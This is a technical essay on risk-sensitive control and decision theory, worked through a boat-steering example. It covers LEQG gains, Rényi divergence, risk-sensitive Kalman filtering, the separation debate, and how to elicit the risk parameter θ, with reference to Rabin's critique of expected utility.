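For the endless boat, a designer who doubts the model but sees it keep fitting the data should lower the gain from 0.884 towards 0.618, while a purely risk-averse designer should keep it at 0.884. A falling gain would be evidence of doubt, provided the designer's estimate of W had not also changed. A constant gain would be harder to interpret, because Hansen and Sargent's original doubter has a fixed θ, never gains confidence, and so would also keep the gain constant.

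The field evidence that Lanzani cites does not settle the question either. In one study, about 40% of people believed a simplified, linear version of the tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. Lanzani attributes the gap to caution about a tax bill that the simple schedule does not predict. Ordinary risk aversion could produce a similar gap, since working more exposes a person to more of the unexplained variation.

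Saving is an even weaker guide. In Hansen and Sargent's model of American consumption, a small amount of doubt has exactly the same effect on saving as making the consumer more patient by raising the quarterly discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995. Prices of risky assets can separate doubt from patience but not from risk aversion, because doubt and risk aversion affect prices through the same matrix.

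Gambles with stated odds are the cleanest way to distinguish fear of chance from fear of a wrong model. Strzalecki starts from Daniel Ellsberg's two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people are indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. Strzalecki's agent, who doubts its model, does the same because it knows the odds for the first urn.

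Applied to control costs, the test asks the designer to value two gambles between 0 and 10. A fair coin decides the first, while for the second the designer has only a best guess that the odds are even. With θ = 0.1, a designer who is purely risk-averse values both at 6.20. One who is risk-neutral but doubts the guessed odds values the coin at 5 and the other gamble at 6.20. A person can have both attitudes, and Strzalecki uses the two answers to measure them separately. The sure amount that the person considers equal to the known gamble determines the curvature of their utility, and the sure amount equal to the unknown one then determines θ. Given Hansen and Miao's warning, a θ measured with an urn may not apply to a boat.

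### Steering towards a target distribution

Relative entropy can also be used in control without an opponent. The designer specifies an ideal distribution of paths and chooses the control that brings the actual distribution as close to it as possible. The 2026 paper *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* connects this idea to risk sensitivity.

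Start with the paths the system would follow without control, and let S be the total state cost of a path, leaving out the cost of thrust. The target distribution T multiplies the probability of each uncontrolled path by exp(−S/λ), where λ is a positive number, and rescales. It favours cheap paths. For a feedback rule u, let P_u be the distribution of paths under that rule. Its Rényi divergence from the target, of order α, is

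D_α(P_u‖T) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_u[(P_u/T)^(α−1)]

where E_u is the average under P_u. As α approaches 1, this becomes the relative entropy of P_u with respect to T.

The theorem equates two minimisation problems, provided that

θ = (α − 1)/λ and R = (λ/α)BᵀW⁺B

where W⁺ is the inverse of W, or its pseudo-inverse if W has none. Take the rule that minimises the Rényi divergence and multiply its thrust by α. The result is the rule that minimises the certain equivalent of the whole cost, including thrust. The proof implies that the divergence for a thrust u equals a constant plus 1/λ times the certain equivalent for the thrust αu. Orders above 1 correspond to risk aversion, orders between 0 and 1 to risk seeking, and the limit at 1 to risk neutrality.

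The result covers nonlinear systems, but the cost of thrust must be quadratic, and the noise and the controls must act through the same channels. A technical condition also rules out controls that would inject unlimited energy. The formula for R is the most restrictive requirement, because it ties the weight on thrust to the noise. If a designer weights several controls in any other proportion, the risk-sensitive problem has no Rényi counterpart of this form.

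With one state variable and B, R and W all equal to 1, the conditions reduce to λ = α = 1/(1 − θ). The Rényi order is therefore 1.67 when θ = 0.4 and 0.5 when θ = −1, and it goes to infinity as θ approaches 1. When θ is 1 or more, a short run can still have a finite certain equivalent, but no Rényi problem matches it.

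## Why do preferences affect estimation when the state is hidden?

So far the designer has known the boat's position and speed when choosing each thrust. On a real boat, a sensor measures the position with some error, so the designer has to steer by an estimate. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and its variance each time a measurement arrives. If the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the filter computes the exact distribution of the state given the measurements to date.

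In LQG control, estimation and control separate. The designer runs the Kalman filter and applies the gain for a known state to the filter's estimate. James (2003) points out in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* that the filter does not involve the cost function. With an exponential criterion, the estimate also depends on the cost function.

### One correction from an uncertain position

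Suppose the boat's offset x is Gaussian with mean m and variance P, where P now stands for the uncertainty of the estimate. The designer makes one correction u, and the cost is

C = ½u² + ½(x + u)²

Uncertainty about the starting position spreads the final offset just as a later push does, so the earlier one-step results hold with P in place of W. The LQG correction is u = −m/2, which cancels half the estimated offset.

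With the exponential criterion, the part of the certain equivalent that depends on u is

½u² + (m + u)²/(2(1 − θP))

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −m/(2 − θP), which is −2m/3 at θP = 0.5. If the estimate m is 3 metres, the LQG designer corrects by 1.5 metres and the risk-averse designer by 2. Someone who knew the position exactly would correct by half the offset, so the risk-averse designer steers as if the boat were known to be 4 metres off, or 4m/3 for any estimate m at this value of θP.

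### The most adverse plausible position

Whittle showed that the 4 metres can be found directly, without first solving for the thrust. If the designer knew x, the best correction would be −x/2 and the cost would be x²/4. Now let an opponent choose x to make this cost high, subject to a penalty for implausible positions. The penalty is the drop in the log of the probability density from its peak, divided by θ, so the opponent maximises

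x²/4 − (x − m)²/(2θP)

With m = 3, P = 1 and θ = 0.5, this quantity is 2.25 at 3 metres, 3 at 4 metres and 2.25 at 5 metres. Its maximum is at 4 metres, or in general at m/(1 − θP/2). The designer then treats this adverse position as if it were known and applies the ordinary rule. For a risk seeker, the opponent becomes a helper. At θP = −0.5, the helper chooses the position 0.8m, and the correction is 0.4m.

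For a state with several variables, x²/4 becomes the cost-to-go ½xᵀΠx, with Π from the Riccati recursion for a known state. If the estimate has mean μ and covariance P, the same maximisation gives

x̂ = (I − θPΠ)⁻¹μ

Collings, James and Moore (1996) note in *An Information-State Approach to Risk-Sensitive Tracking Problems* that x̂ is sometimes called the minimum stress estimate. "Stress" is Whittle's word for the penalised cost, which is minimised because of his sign convention.

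In the one-step problem, the recipe works only when θP is below 1. The designer has to choose a correction before learning the position, and once θP reaches 1, every correction has an infinite score. The formula for the adverse position doesn't reveal this limit, because it stays finite until θP = 2. When θP is just below 1, the designer acts as if the offset were almost 2m and corrects by almost all of m.

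### Costs that the designer cannot see

When a run has only one decision, the designer can still take μ and P from the Kalman filter and adjust the estimate afterwards, but over several steps the filter itself has to change.

When the state is known, the exponential of the past cost multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the steering. When the state is hidden, the designer doesn't know where the boat has been or how much cost has already built up, so the factor differs from one possible history to another.

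Suppose two tracks fit the measurements equally well. On the first, the cost so far is 5 and the boat is now 2 metres to the left of the line. On the second, the cost so far is 15 and the boat is 2 metres to the right. With one correction left and the cost function above, the LQG designer doesn't steer. At θ = 0.1, the risk-averse designer gives the second track exp(0.1 × 10), or e, times the weight of the first, and steers about 0.4 metres to the left. The weights differ because disutility depends on the total cost and rises faster when that total is high. One more unit of cost adds about 2.7 times as much disutility on the second track, so it makes sense to guard against that case first. If the past costs were equal, the risk-averse designer wouldn't steer either.

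The Gaussian case works the same way. Suppose the estimated offset is 3 metres with variance 1, θ is 0.25, and the boat sits still for a second without thrust, pushes or a new measurement. This adds a cost of ½x², which the designer can't observe. Multiplying the bell curve for x by exp(θx²/2) gives another bell curve, with mean 3/(1 − 0.25) = 4 and variance 4/3. With these numbers, the one-step rule gives a correction of 2.4 metres. A designer who ignored the cost of the past second would correct by 1.71 metres, and an LQG designer by 1.5.

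### The modified filter

Let each measurement be y = Hx + e, where H describes what the sensor responds to and e is a Gaussian error with mean zero and covariance M. Before the measurement at time t arrives, the designer has a predicted mean mₜ and covariance Nₜ. Each second then has four steps:

1. Take in the measurement: Pₜ = (Nₜ⁻¹ + HᵀM⁻¹H)⁻¹ and μₜ = mₜ + PₜHᵀM⁻¹(yₜ − Hmₜ).
2. Choose the thrust: x̂ₜ = (I − θPₜΠₜ)⁻¹μₜ and uₜ = −Kₜx̂ₜ, with Kₜ and Πₜ as for a known state.
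3. Weight by the cost just incurred: P̃ₜ = (Pₜ⁻¹ − θQ)⁻¹ and μ̃ₜ = P̃ₜPₜ⁻¹μₜ.
4. Predict the next state: mₜ₊₁ = Aμ̃ₜ + Buₜ and Nₜ₊₁ = AP̃ₜAᵀ + W.

Without the third step, the first and last steps are the ordinary Kalman filter. The third step multiplies the bell curve by exp(½θxᵀQx), which subtracts θQ from the inverse covariance. This factor omits the cost of thrust because the designer knows what thrust the boat used. The score is finite only if Pₜ⁻¹ − θQ and Nₜ₊₁⁻¹ − θΠₜ₊₁ are both positive definite. Collings and colleagues combine the steps into one pair of equations for a controller that receives each measurement one time step late.

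The filter reduces to the ordinary Kalman filter when θ is zero or when the hidden part of the state has no direct cost. Hansen and Sargent (2010) single out the second case in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*. An example is a boat that measures its position exactly but has to estimate the current. Its past costs depend only on known positions and thrusts, so a standard Kalman filter can estimate the current. The thrust still has to allow for the adverse current, through x̂.

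The table shows the method applied to the infinite-horizon boat example. A, B, Q, R and W all equal 1, and the position sensor's error also has variance 1.

| θ | Weight on each new measurement | Gain K for a known position | x̂ for each metre of μ | Thrust for each metre of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 1.12 | 0.744 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.725 | 1.28 | 0.927 |
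| 0.3 | 0.642 | 0.796 | 1.53 | 1.216 |

The sensor lowers the critical θ from 0.5 to about 0.308. The weight on new measurements hardly changes, and most of the extra thrust comes from the adverse estimate. At θ = 0.2, pairing an ordinary Kalman filter with the risk-averse gain for a known position gives an infinite score over a long run, while the correct controller's score is finite.

Past costs affect estimation even when the decision maker can't control the state. Hansen and Sargent give the example of a decision maker whose only task is to estimate a state, at a cost equal to half the squared error. For a single estimate, the conditional mean is best whatever θ is. For a long series of estimates of a drifting boat's position, with the same noise and sensor, the covariance equations are those of the table, so the weight on each new measurement is 0.633 at θ = 0.2 and 0.787 at θ = 0.9.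 The decision maker can't see how large the past errors were, and gives extra weight to the histories in which they were large.

### Does separation survive?

Published results appear to conflict here. Whittle announced in 1981 that modified versions of certainty equivalence and the separation theorem still hold. Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983) solved the continuous-time problem in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index* and concluded that separation does not hold in general.

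Their result was a surprise for another reason. Earlier work had covered special cases, such as costs on the final state alone or a system without noise of its own, and Bensoussan and van Schuppen report that people had long believed the general problem had no controller with a finite number of variables. They found one with as many variables as the state. In the notation used here, its filter is

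dμ = (Aμ + Bu)dt + PHᵀM⁻¹(dy − Hμ dt) + θPQμ dt

dP/dt = AP + PAᵀ + W − P(HᵀM⁻¹H − θQ)P

The term θPQμ moves the estimate towards states with higher cost. The equation for P mirrors the continuous-time Riccati equation for the controller, with Q and W exchanged. Noise had the same effect as weaker controls in the controller's equation, and a larger penalty on state errors has the same effect on P as a less accurate sensor. In *Some Results on Optimal Control for a Partially Observed Linear Stochastic System*, Duncan and Pasik-Duncan take the filter as given, derive the controller by a shorter route, and suggest that a duality of this kind may hold between estimation and control.

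The two versions describe the same controller but arrange the calculation differently. Whittle's version computes P forwards in time and Π backwards, independently, and combines them only at the end to obtain x̂. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, calls this last step recoupling. Bensoussan and van Schuppen apply a gain directly to μ, using the matrix S = Π(I − θPΠ)⁻¹ in place of Π, so their control equation contains P from the start. Both versions give the same thrust because Sμ = Πx̂.

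What remains is a disagreement about the word "separation", which covers several properties that happen to coincide in LQG control.

| Property | LQG | LEQG with a hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The designer can compute P and Π independently | Yes | Yes |
| The thrust is the known-state rule applied to an estimate | Yes | Yes, with the adverse estimate x̂ |
| The filter is the same whatever the cost | Yes | Only if past state costs are known or zero |
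| The estimate is the conditional mean | Yes | Generally no |

Whittle's claim is based on the first two rows, and Bensoussan and van Schuppen's on the last two. James likewise describes the LEQG controller as separated, but with a filter that depends on the cost. In *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986), Whittle returned to the question of what the terms should mean.

Even the second row can fail outside linear systems with quadratic costs. In *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (1994), James, Baras and Elliott replace the mean and covariance with a function that gives every possible current state a weight that includes past costs. The optimal control depends on that function. They show that in the small-noise limit, applying the known-state rule to a single adverse state is optimal if a certain saddle-point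 condition holds. They also cite a counterexample by Bo Bernhardsson in which the rule fails.

### Leaving the past out

A designer could keep the ordinary Kalman filter by leaving past costs out of the criterion, as Vitale does by counting only present and future costs at each date. The thrust would still depend on (I − θPΠ)⁻¹ times the filter's estimate. In the example of the boat that sat still for a second, this gives the correction of 1.71 metres.

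The drawback of dropping the past cost is inconsistency over time. Before that second began, a designer minimising the certain equivalent of the whole run would have planned to correct by 2.4 metres. A designer who now drops the past cost prefers 1.71 metres, despite having learned nothing new in the meantime. Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, accept a similar trade-off for a decision maker who doubts the model. The ordinary conditional distribution still summarises the measurements, but the worst-case beliefs about the hidden state at different dates are inconsistent with one another, although those about what the decision maker can observe remain consistent.

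Someone who cares about the total cost of a run has no reason to leave out past costs, since fuel already burned counts toward the total whether or not anyone measured it. Leaving them out is easier to defend when there is no natural total, as for a boat that never stops.

### Belief and desire

Decision theory usually separates beliefs, which are based on evidence, from desires, so a filter that depends on the price of fuel looks like wishful thinking or undue pessimism. James describes the filter's state as knowledge "tempered by" purpose.

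But the designer's beliefs haven't changed. In the first example, the position has mean 3 metres and variance 1, and a risk-averse designer asked where the boat probably is should give those figures. The exponential criterion averages exp(θC) over that distribution. The calculation then produces the 4 metres, which is convenient to use in the steering rule. Bensoussan and van Schuppen likewise warn that their filter's density is generally not the conditional density of the state.

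The example of the two tracks shows that the designer needs more than a belief about the boat's present position. The boat was equally likely to be on either side of the line, and the designer steered left because of where it might have been earlier. The designer therefore also needs a belief about the cost already incurred. The modified filter combines position and that cost in one bell curve, so the curve can't be read as a belief about position alone.

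The adverse position x̂ depends on the weight given to thrust in the cost function. With the estimate at 3 metres and θP at 0.5, multiplying that weight by nine moves x̂ from 4 metres to 5.45, because an offset is more serious when the thrust needed to correct it is penalised more heavily. Dividing the original weight by nine instead moves x̂ to 3.16. This shows that x̂ is not a belief about where the boat is, which would have stayed the same in both cases because no measurement arrived.

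## Is the quadratic cost already a utility?

Every design so far has applied the exponential to a quadratic cost with given weights in Q and R. Whether this makes sense depends on how the designer chose the weights.

Suppose an engineer asks the boat's owner which sure distance from the line would be as bad as an even chance of finishing 0 or 2 metres off. The owner says 1.41 metres, as an LQG designer would, so the engineer adopts the quadratic cost. Because the owner's answer came from judging a gamble, this cost already includes the owner's attitude to risk. It is a von Neumann–Morgenstern disutility, and the owner ranks gambles by its expected value. If the engineer adds an exponential with θ = 0.5, the gamble becomes equivalent to a sure 1.57 metres, which contradicts the owner's answer.

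The engineer could instead ask a question that involves no chance. The owner might say that being 3 metres off for one second and 4 metres off for the next is as bad as being 5 metres off and then exactly on the line. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the quadratic cost fits this answer too. But the answer only ranks runs whose outcomes are known, and any function that rises with C, such as √C or exp(C), would rank those runs in the same order. The owner's attitude to risk is still unknown, so θ could have any value, and the right function might not be an exponential.

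Many designers ask neither question. They often start with Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable error or effort, and then adjust the weights until simulated runs look right. If the simulations include noise, these adjustments can build in caution. Suppose a designer likes how the endless boat behaves with W = 1 and a gain of 0.725. This gain is optimal at θ = 0.2 with every weight equal to 1, but it is also optimal for a risk-neutral designer who lowers R to 0.524. The two designs differ only when the noise changes. If W doubles, the designer using θ = 0.2 raises the gain to 0.884, while the risk-neutral designer keeps it at 0.725. A designer who has already lowered R to get a faster response and then adds θ = 0.2 counts the same caution twice, and gets a gain of 0.790 at W = 1.

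### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe a person who is indifferent between three oranges and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so this person is risk-averse by Arrow and Pratt's definition. But if this person values going from none to three as much as going from three to eight, then three oranges lie halfway in value between none and eight, and the diminishing value of extra oranges fully explains the indifference. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk-neutral.

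A measurable value function v records how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another when no chance is involved. The difference v(w) − v(x) is larger than v(y) − v(z) exactly when the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. Like a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u, v is fixed up to scale and origin, but u represents preferences between gambles, so the two functions need not agree. The person is relatively risk-neutral if u is a straight-line function of v, relatively risk-averse if u curves downward as a function of v, and relatively risk-seeking if it curves upward.

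Fleisher (1985), in *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk*, warns that economists already use "relative risk aversion" for an Arrow–Pratt coefficient, and prefers the term "intrinsic risk aversion".

Dyer and Sarin prove that the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of u is the sum of two parts, one from the curvature of v and one from the curvature of u as a function of v. When the boat's only cost is ½x², the disutility of finishing at a distance x is (exp(θx²/2) − 1)/θ, and dividing its second derivative by its first gives the aversion to spread in distance:

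1/x + θx

The first term comes from the square, so an LQG designer would have it too, and the second comes from the exponential. At θ = 0.25 and a distance of 2 metres, each contributes 0.5. The square contributes more closer to the line, and the exponential contributes more further out.

David Bell and Howard Raiffa had drawn the same distinction in a 1979 manuscript, later published as *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988). In their example, someone is indifferent between $1,500 and an even chance of $0 or $5,000. The gamble averages $2,500, and Bell and Raiffa ask how much of the $1,000 gap comes from the first $2,500 being worth more than the second, and how much from nervousness about the gamble. Dyer and Sarin report that Bell and Raiffa also argued that a rational person's nervousness, measured on the scale of v, should be the same at every level of v. Utility must then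 be linear in v or proportional to −exp(−kv), with the sign reversed if k is negative.

If the value of a run is v = −C, that utility becomes −exp(kC). Maximising its expected value is LEQG control with θ = k. On this reading, C measures how bad each run is, and θ separately represents the designer's attitude to not knowing which run will occur.

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, reach the same form by a different route. They imagine a second good, a yardstick, whose amount simply adds to the value of the first. For the boat it could be a fixed harbour fee y, measured in units of cost. The key assumption is that the fee never affects which gamble over runs the owner prefers. Then D(c + y) and D(c) must rank gambles identically, so for each y one is a rescaled version of the other:

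D(c + y) = a(y)·D(c) + b(y)

If we differentiate twice with respect to c and divide the second derivative by the first, we find that D''/D' is the same at c + y as at c. Since y can be anything, the ratio is constant, so D is linear or exponential.

The assumption of constant intrinsic risk aversion is easy to break. The captain with enough fuel for a cost of 8 preferred a sure cost of 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10. If an extra cost of 4 must also come out of the fuel, the sure option totals 9 and the boat runs out, while the gamble totals 4 or 14 and gets the boat home half the time, so the captain should switch to the gamble. Constant intrinsic risk aversion is therefore reasonable only when the possible costs cannot cross a threshold of this kind.

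Alaoui and Penta's main example is a profit-maximising firm, which values every dollar equally when nothing is uncertain. They point out that such a firm need not be risk-neutral, although economists commonly infer that it must be, and they note that firms buy insurance. So even if C is a bill in dollars for fuel and late deliveries, it isn't automatically a utility.

### Does strength of preference mean anything?

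Many economists would reject the distinction. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, trace the objection to the early twentieth century, when economists decided to rely only on observable choices. The judgement that going from $0 to $10 is a bigger improvement than going from $100 to $110 comes from introspection, and most economists regard it as meaningless. Dyer and Sarin partly agree, since they accept that observed choices cannot verify people's ratings or comparisons of intensity. If the objection is right, there is no v for C to measure, and a designer can learn what to minimise only from choices between gambles.

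John Harsanyi took a third position, accepting strength of preference but holding that choices between gambles should depend on nothing else. If C measured strength of preference, a designer who agreed with him would have to set θ to zero. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn disagreed, because the axioms behind strength of preference don't involve risk and so don't imply how anyone should gamble. In *Welfare vs. Utility* (2025), Franz Dietrich similarly objected that Harsanyi's work on social welfare assumes without argument that society is neutral to risk in welfare.

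For control costs, a good reply to the economists' objection is that introspection isn't needed. Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, uses a theorem by Gérard Debreu about preferences over several goods, or over the same good at several times. Under suitable conditions, choices between sure bundles are enough to construct a value function for each good, and the sum of these values ranks the bundles. The conditions include independence, meaning that preferences among some of the goods don't depend on the amounts of the others. A quadratic cost is already a sum over time steps. The comparison of 3 and 4 metres with 5 and 0 was a choice between sure bundles, and enough such choices fix C up to scale and origin. They don't show whether a cost of 4 *feels* twice as bad as a cost of 2, but the designer of a controller doesn't need to know that.

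Attitude to risk then also shows in choices, so nobody has to report how strongly they feel. Aumann adopts a test by Scott Richard which, applied to the boat, gives its owner two options. In the first, a coin toss decides which of two seconds the boat spends 2 metres off the line, and it spends the other exactly on the line. In the second, the toss decides whether the boat is 2 metres off in both seconds or in neither. One bad second costs 2, so the first option always costs 2 and the second costs 0 or 4. A risk-neutral owner is indifferent. An owner who prefers the first option is risk-averse, and at θ = 0.25 would consider the second equivalent to a sure cost of 2.48.

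Aumann also gives a less flattering definition of risk aversion. Suppose the same owner repeatedly faces an even chance of 0 or 4, with independent coin tosses, and each time accepts a sure cost of 2.48 instead. The gambles would cost an average of 2 per round. With probability 1, the owner's total cost eventually exceeds that of someone who accepted every gamble and stays higher from then on, which is worse by the owner's own ranking of sure outcomes. An owner who faces many independent runs and cares only about their total cost therefore has reason to keep θ small.

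Abdellaoui and colleagues defend introspection more directly. They measured each subject's utility of money in four ways, one of which used strength-of-preference judgements instead of choices. This introspective measure agreed with two of the others. The fourth, based on gambles with a two-thirds chance of the better prize, disagreed when they assumed expected utility but agreed when they used prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities. People typically distort a probability of one third very little and a probability of two thirds a lot.

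This supports the idea that v is real, but it casts some doubt on Bell and Raiffa's view. If v and u differ only because researchers assumed expected utility, the apparent exponential transform of value may be a distortion of probabilities. An engineer who wants the owner's considered attitude to risk, without that distortion, would then find θ closer to zero than the value implied by the owner's raw answers. But the experiment used monetary gains, so it is unclear how much of this applies to costs.

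### Comparing value and utility in experiments

L. Robin Keller's *An Empirical Investigation of Relative Risk Aversion* (1985), an early test of Dyer and Sarin's idea, compares the two functions in 29 cases. Only three cases showed relative risk neutrality, where the functions are the same. Ten showed relative risk aversion, and the other 16 showed neither. The same person could also have different relative risk attitudes toward different attributes.

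The first result counts against Harsanyi, at least as a description of what people do. The last counts against a shortcut that Dyer and Sarin suggested. Someone buying a car may easily answer questions about gambles over its price but struggle with questions about gambles over its looks. Dyer and Sarin proposed measuring the relative risk attitude on price and applying it to looks, conjecturing that it would be the same for both. A boat designer might similarly hope to measure θ on fuel bills and apply it to distance from the line. Keller's finding suggests measuring θ on the combined cost instead.

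A much larger field study by Ale Smidts, *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (1997), measured both functions for 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, in two consecutive years. An exponential relationship between u and v fit the data clearly better than a linear one, as Bell and Raiffa would have predicted. But most of the farmers were intrinsically risk-seeking. The average attitude did not change significantly from one year to the next, but the correlation between a farmer's two measurements was low. A single measurement of a person's θ may therefore be a poor predictor of their θ a year later, either because attitudes drift or because the measurements are noisy.

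Expected utility, with or without an exponential, uses one continuous function for both sure and risky choices, which may also be a problem. Chung et al., in *Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, measured both kinds of choice in one experiment and found a pattern of discontinuity that no existing theory predicts.

None of this settles what a designer should do. For decisions that involve several experts, Dyer and Sarin advise asking the experts only for value functions and taking the risk attitude from whoever is responsible for the decision. This seems sensible here too. For the boat, the engineers would supply Q and R from trade-offs that involve no risk, and the owner would supply θ.

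### Finding θ with one question

θ has units of 1/cost, so multiplying Q, Qₙ and R by k and dividing θ by k leaves the optimal controller unchanged. A value such as θ = 0.2 is therefore meaningful only alongside the weights, and it is a mistake to copy it from another paper without them.

Alaoui and Penta encounter the same problem with a firm that holds foreign currency. If one unit of that currency is worth d dollars and the firm's risk coefficient is α per dollar, its coefficient per foreign unit is αd. An observer who sees only gambles in the foreign currency and doesn't know the exchange rate can determine αd but not α.

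One indifference judgement is enough to fix θ once the weights are set. Ask the owner to imagine a run with a known cost and then offer an even chance of reducing that cost by G or increasing it by G/2. For small G most people accept. Find the G at which the owner is indifferent. The known cost multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same factor and cancels, leaving

½exp(−θG) + ½exp(θG/2) = 1

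Writing z for exp(θG/2) turns this into z³ − 2z² + 1 = 0, which factors as (z − 1)(z² − z − 1) = 0. The root z = 1 is the case θ = 0. The other positive root is the golden ratio, 1.618, and so

θ = 2 ln(1.618)/G ≈ 0.96/G

θ is roughly one over the largest G the owner would accept. An owner who is just willing to swap a sure cost of 10 for an even chance of 6 or 12 has G = 4 and θ = 0.241.

Few people have intuitions about units of cost, so the engineer should translate them into distances. With a weight of 1, costs of 6, 10 and 12 correspond to finishing 3.46, 4.47 and 4.90 metres off the line. The translation relies on Q and R having come from trade-offs between sure outcomes. If they came from choices between gambles and the owner answers consistently, the owner will accept every such offer, and the engineer will correctly find θ = 0.

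It helps to compare the answer with the critical θ before using it. For the endless boat with W = 1, breakdown begins at θ = 0.5, which corresponds to G = 1.92. An owner who refuses an even chance of lowering the cost by 1.92 or raising it by 0.96 has a θ above 0.5, so every controller has an infinite score. Finishing 1.39 metres off the line rather than on it adds 0.96 to the cost. An owner could easily refuse that gamble without meaning that all ways of steering the boat are equally terrible.

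### Large stakes

A θ that describes modest gambles well can give absurd answers for big ones. Offer the same owner an even chance of saving S or paying an extra L. The owner accepts only if

½exp(−θS) + ½exp(θL) < 1

The first term is always positive, so exp(θL) must be less than 2. The owner therefore refuses every even gamble with an extra cost above (ln 2)/θ, however large the possible saving. At θ = 0.241, the limit is 2.88.

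Suppose the boat is certain to finish 10 metres off the line, at a cost of 50, and someone offers an even chance of finishing exactly on the line or 10.3 metres off. The owner refuses because the bad outcome adds about 3 to the cost, though almost any real owner would accept at once.

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, mentions an example by Bengt Hansson that uses the same function for money. A person with constant absolute risk aversion who is indifferent between $7 and an even chance of $0 or $21 will prefer the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 40% chance of paying anything, however large the prize. Relative to the sure $7, Hansson's gamble is a gain of $14 or a loss of $7, so it is equivalent to the question about G and G/2.

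Rabin showed that the problem is not specific to exponential utility. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser has an increasing, concave utility of wealth and turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. That person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining *any* amount. This follows because the refusals compound. For example, someone who refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 values the eleventh dollar gained at no more than 10/11 of the tenth dollar lost. If they refuse at every wealth level, the value of a dollar shrinks by this factor repeatedly as wealth rises, and with $880 more, an extra dollar is worth at most 1/2,000 as much as the tenth dollar lost. An exponential disutility has this kind of decline built in. At θ = 0.241, each unit of cost saved makes the next one worth 21% less, and after 20 units another is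 worth less than 1% of the first.

I don't think we can defend a controller against Rabin's argument by saying that the argument concerns the value of money, while θ expresses a dislike of risk that has nothing to do with value.

 The theorem uses only the shape of u, so the refusals follow whatever the reason for that shape.

In another defence, James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied to Rabin that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income, as *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) reports. This defence depends on leaving the utility of large incomes open. It therefore doesn't help a designer who has chosen the exponential, which fixes the disutility of large costs, even though the cost of one run is more like income than lifetime wealth.

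Treating runs separately doesn't solve the problem with exponential utility either, because it makes the certainty equivalents of independent costs add up. An owner who refuses one gamble with an even chance of lowering the cost by 4 or raising it by 2 must also refuse a hundred independent gambles of the same kind offered together. Those hundred lower the total cost by 100 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of raising it. Rabin gives the same odds for a hundred bets on losing $100 or gaining $200, and considers it plainly irrational to turn them down.

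Unlike wealth, which has no upper limit, a quadratic control cost can't fall below zero, so no gamble can offer the owner an unlimited saving. The table shows the largest extra cost each owner would risk for an even chance of eliminating the cost.

| Sure cost | Extra cost a risk-neutral owner would risk | Extra cost an owner with θ = 0.241 would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.20 |
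| 10 | 10 | 2.69 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.88 |

The cautious owner seems reasonable in the first two rows, but by the last row the caution is ridiculous. The objection is therefore weak when total costs are at most a few times 1/θ and strong when they are much larger, as they are in any long run.

Rabin thinks people refuse small gambles mainly because they weigh losses more heavily than gains and judge each gamble in isolation. If so, an engineer who asks about small stakes measures those habits and extrapolates them to the whole run. It is safer to ask about stakes as large as the uncertainty the controller will face. Over 100 seconds with W = 1 and the LQG gain, the boat's total cost averages about 81 with a standard deviation of about 13. An owner who is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of lowering the cost by 26 or raising it by 13 has θ = 0.037,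 and the best gain for a long run is then 0.635. The θ of 0.241 from the smaller gamble would have given a gain of 0.752.

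## Why the exponential and not another function?

If the exponential makes an owner's caution sensible at a cost of 5 but ridiculous at a cost of 100, the owner may need a different disutility. Many risk-averse disutilities rise more gently. The argument for the exponential is that only it and the straight line meet certain conditions on preferences. The strength of that argument depends on whether those conditions fit the owner's preferences.

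### Adding a sure cost

Howard and Matheson justify the exponential with a condition that decision analysts call the delta property. If the cost of every outcome of a gamble rises by the same amount, the certain equivalent must rise by that amount too. An owner who values an even gamble between costs of 0 and 10 at 6.20 must therefore value one between 100 and 110 at 106.20.

*Exponential Disutility Functions in Transportation Problems* (Cheu and Kreinovich, 2007) defends the condition with the example of a driver choosing between two routes. One takes, say, 7 minutes, and the other takes 1 or 10 with equal probability. On another day, the driver first spends an extra minute leaving a parking garage. It would be odd if that unavoidable minute changed the choice of route, but it does when disutility is the square of the total time. Without the delay, the 7-minute route has a disutility of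 49 and the uncertain route has an expected disutility of 50.5, so the driver prefers the 7-minute route. With the delay, the values become 64 and 62.5, so the driver prefers the uncertain route.

For someone who minimises expected disutility, a short argument shows which functions avoid this. Find the probability p at which the owner is indifferent between a sure cost of 1 and a gamble that costs 2 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Then D(1) = p·D(2) + (1 − p)·D(0), which rearranges to

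D(2) − D(1) = ((1 − p)/p) · (D(1) − D(0))

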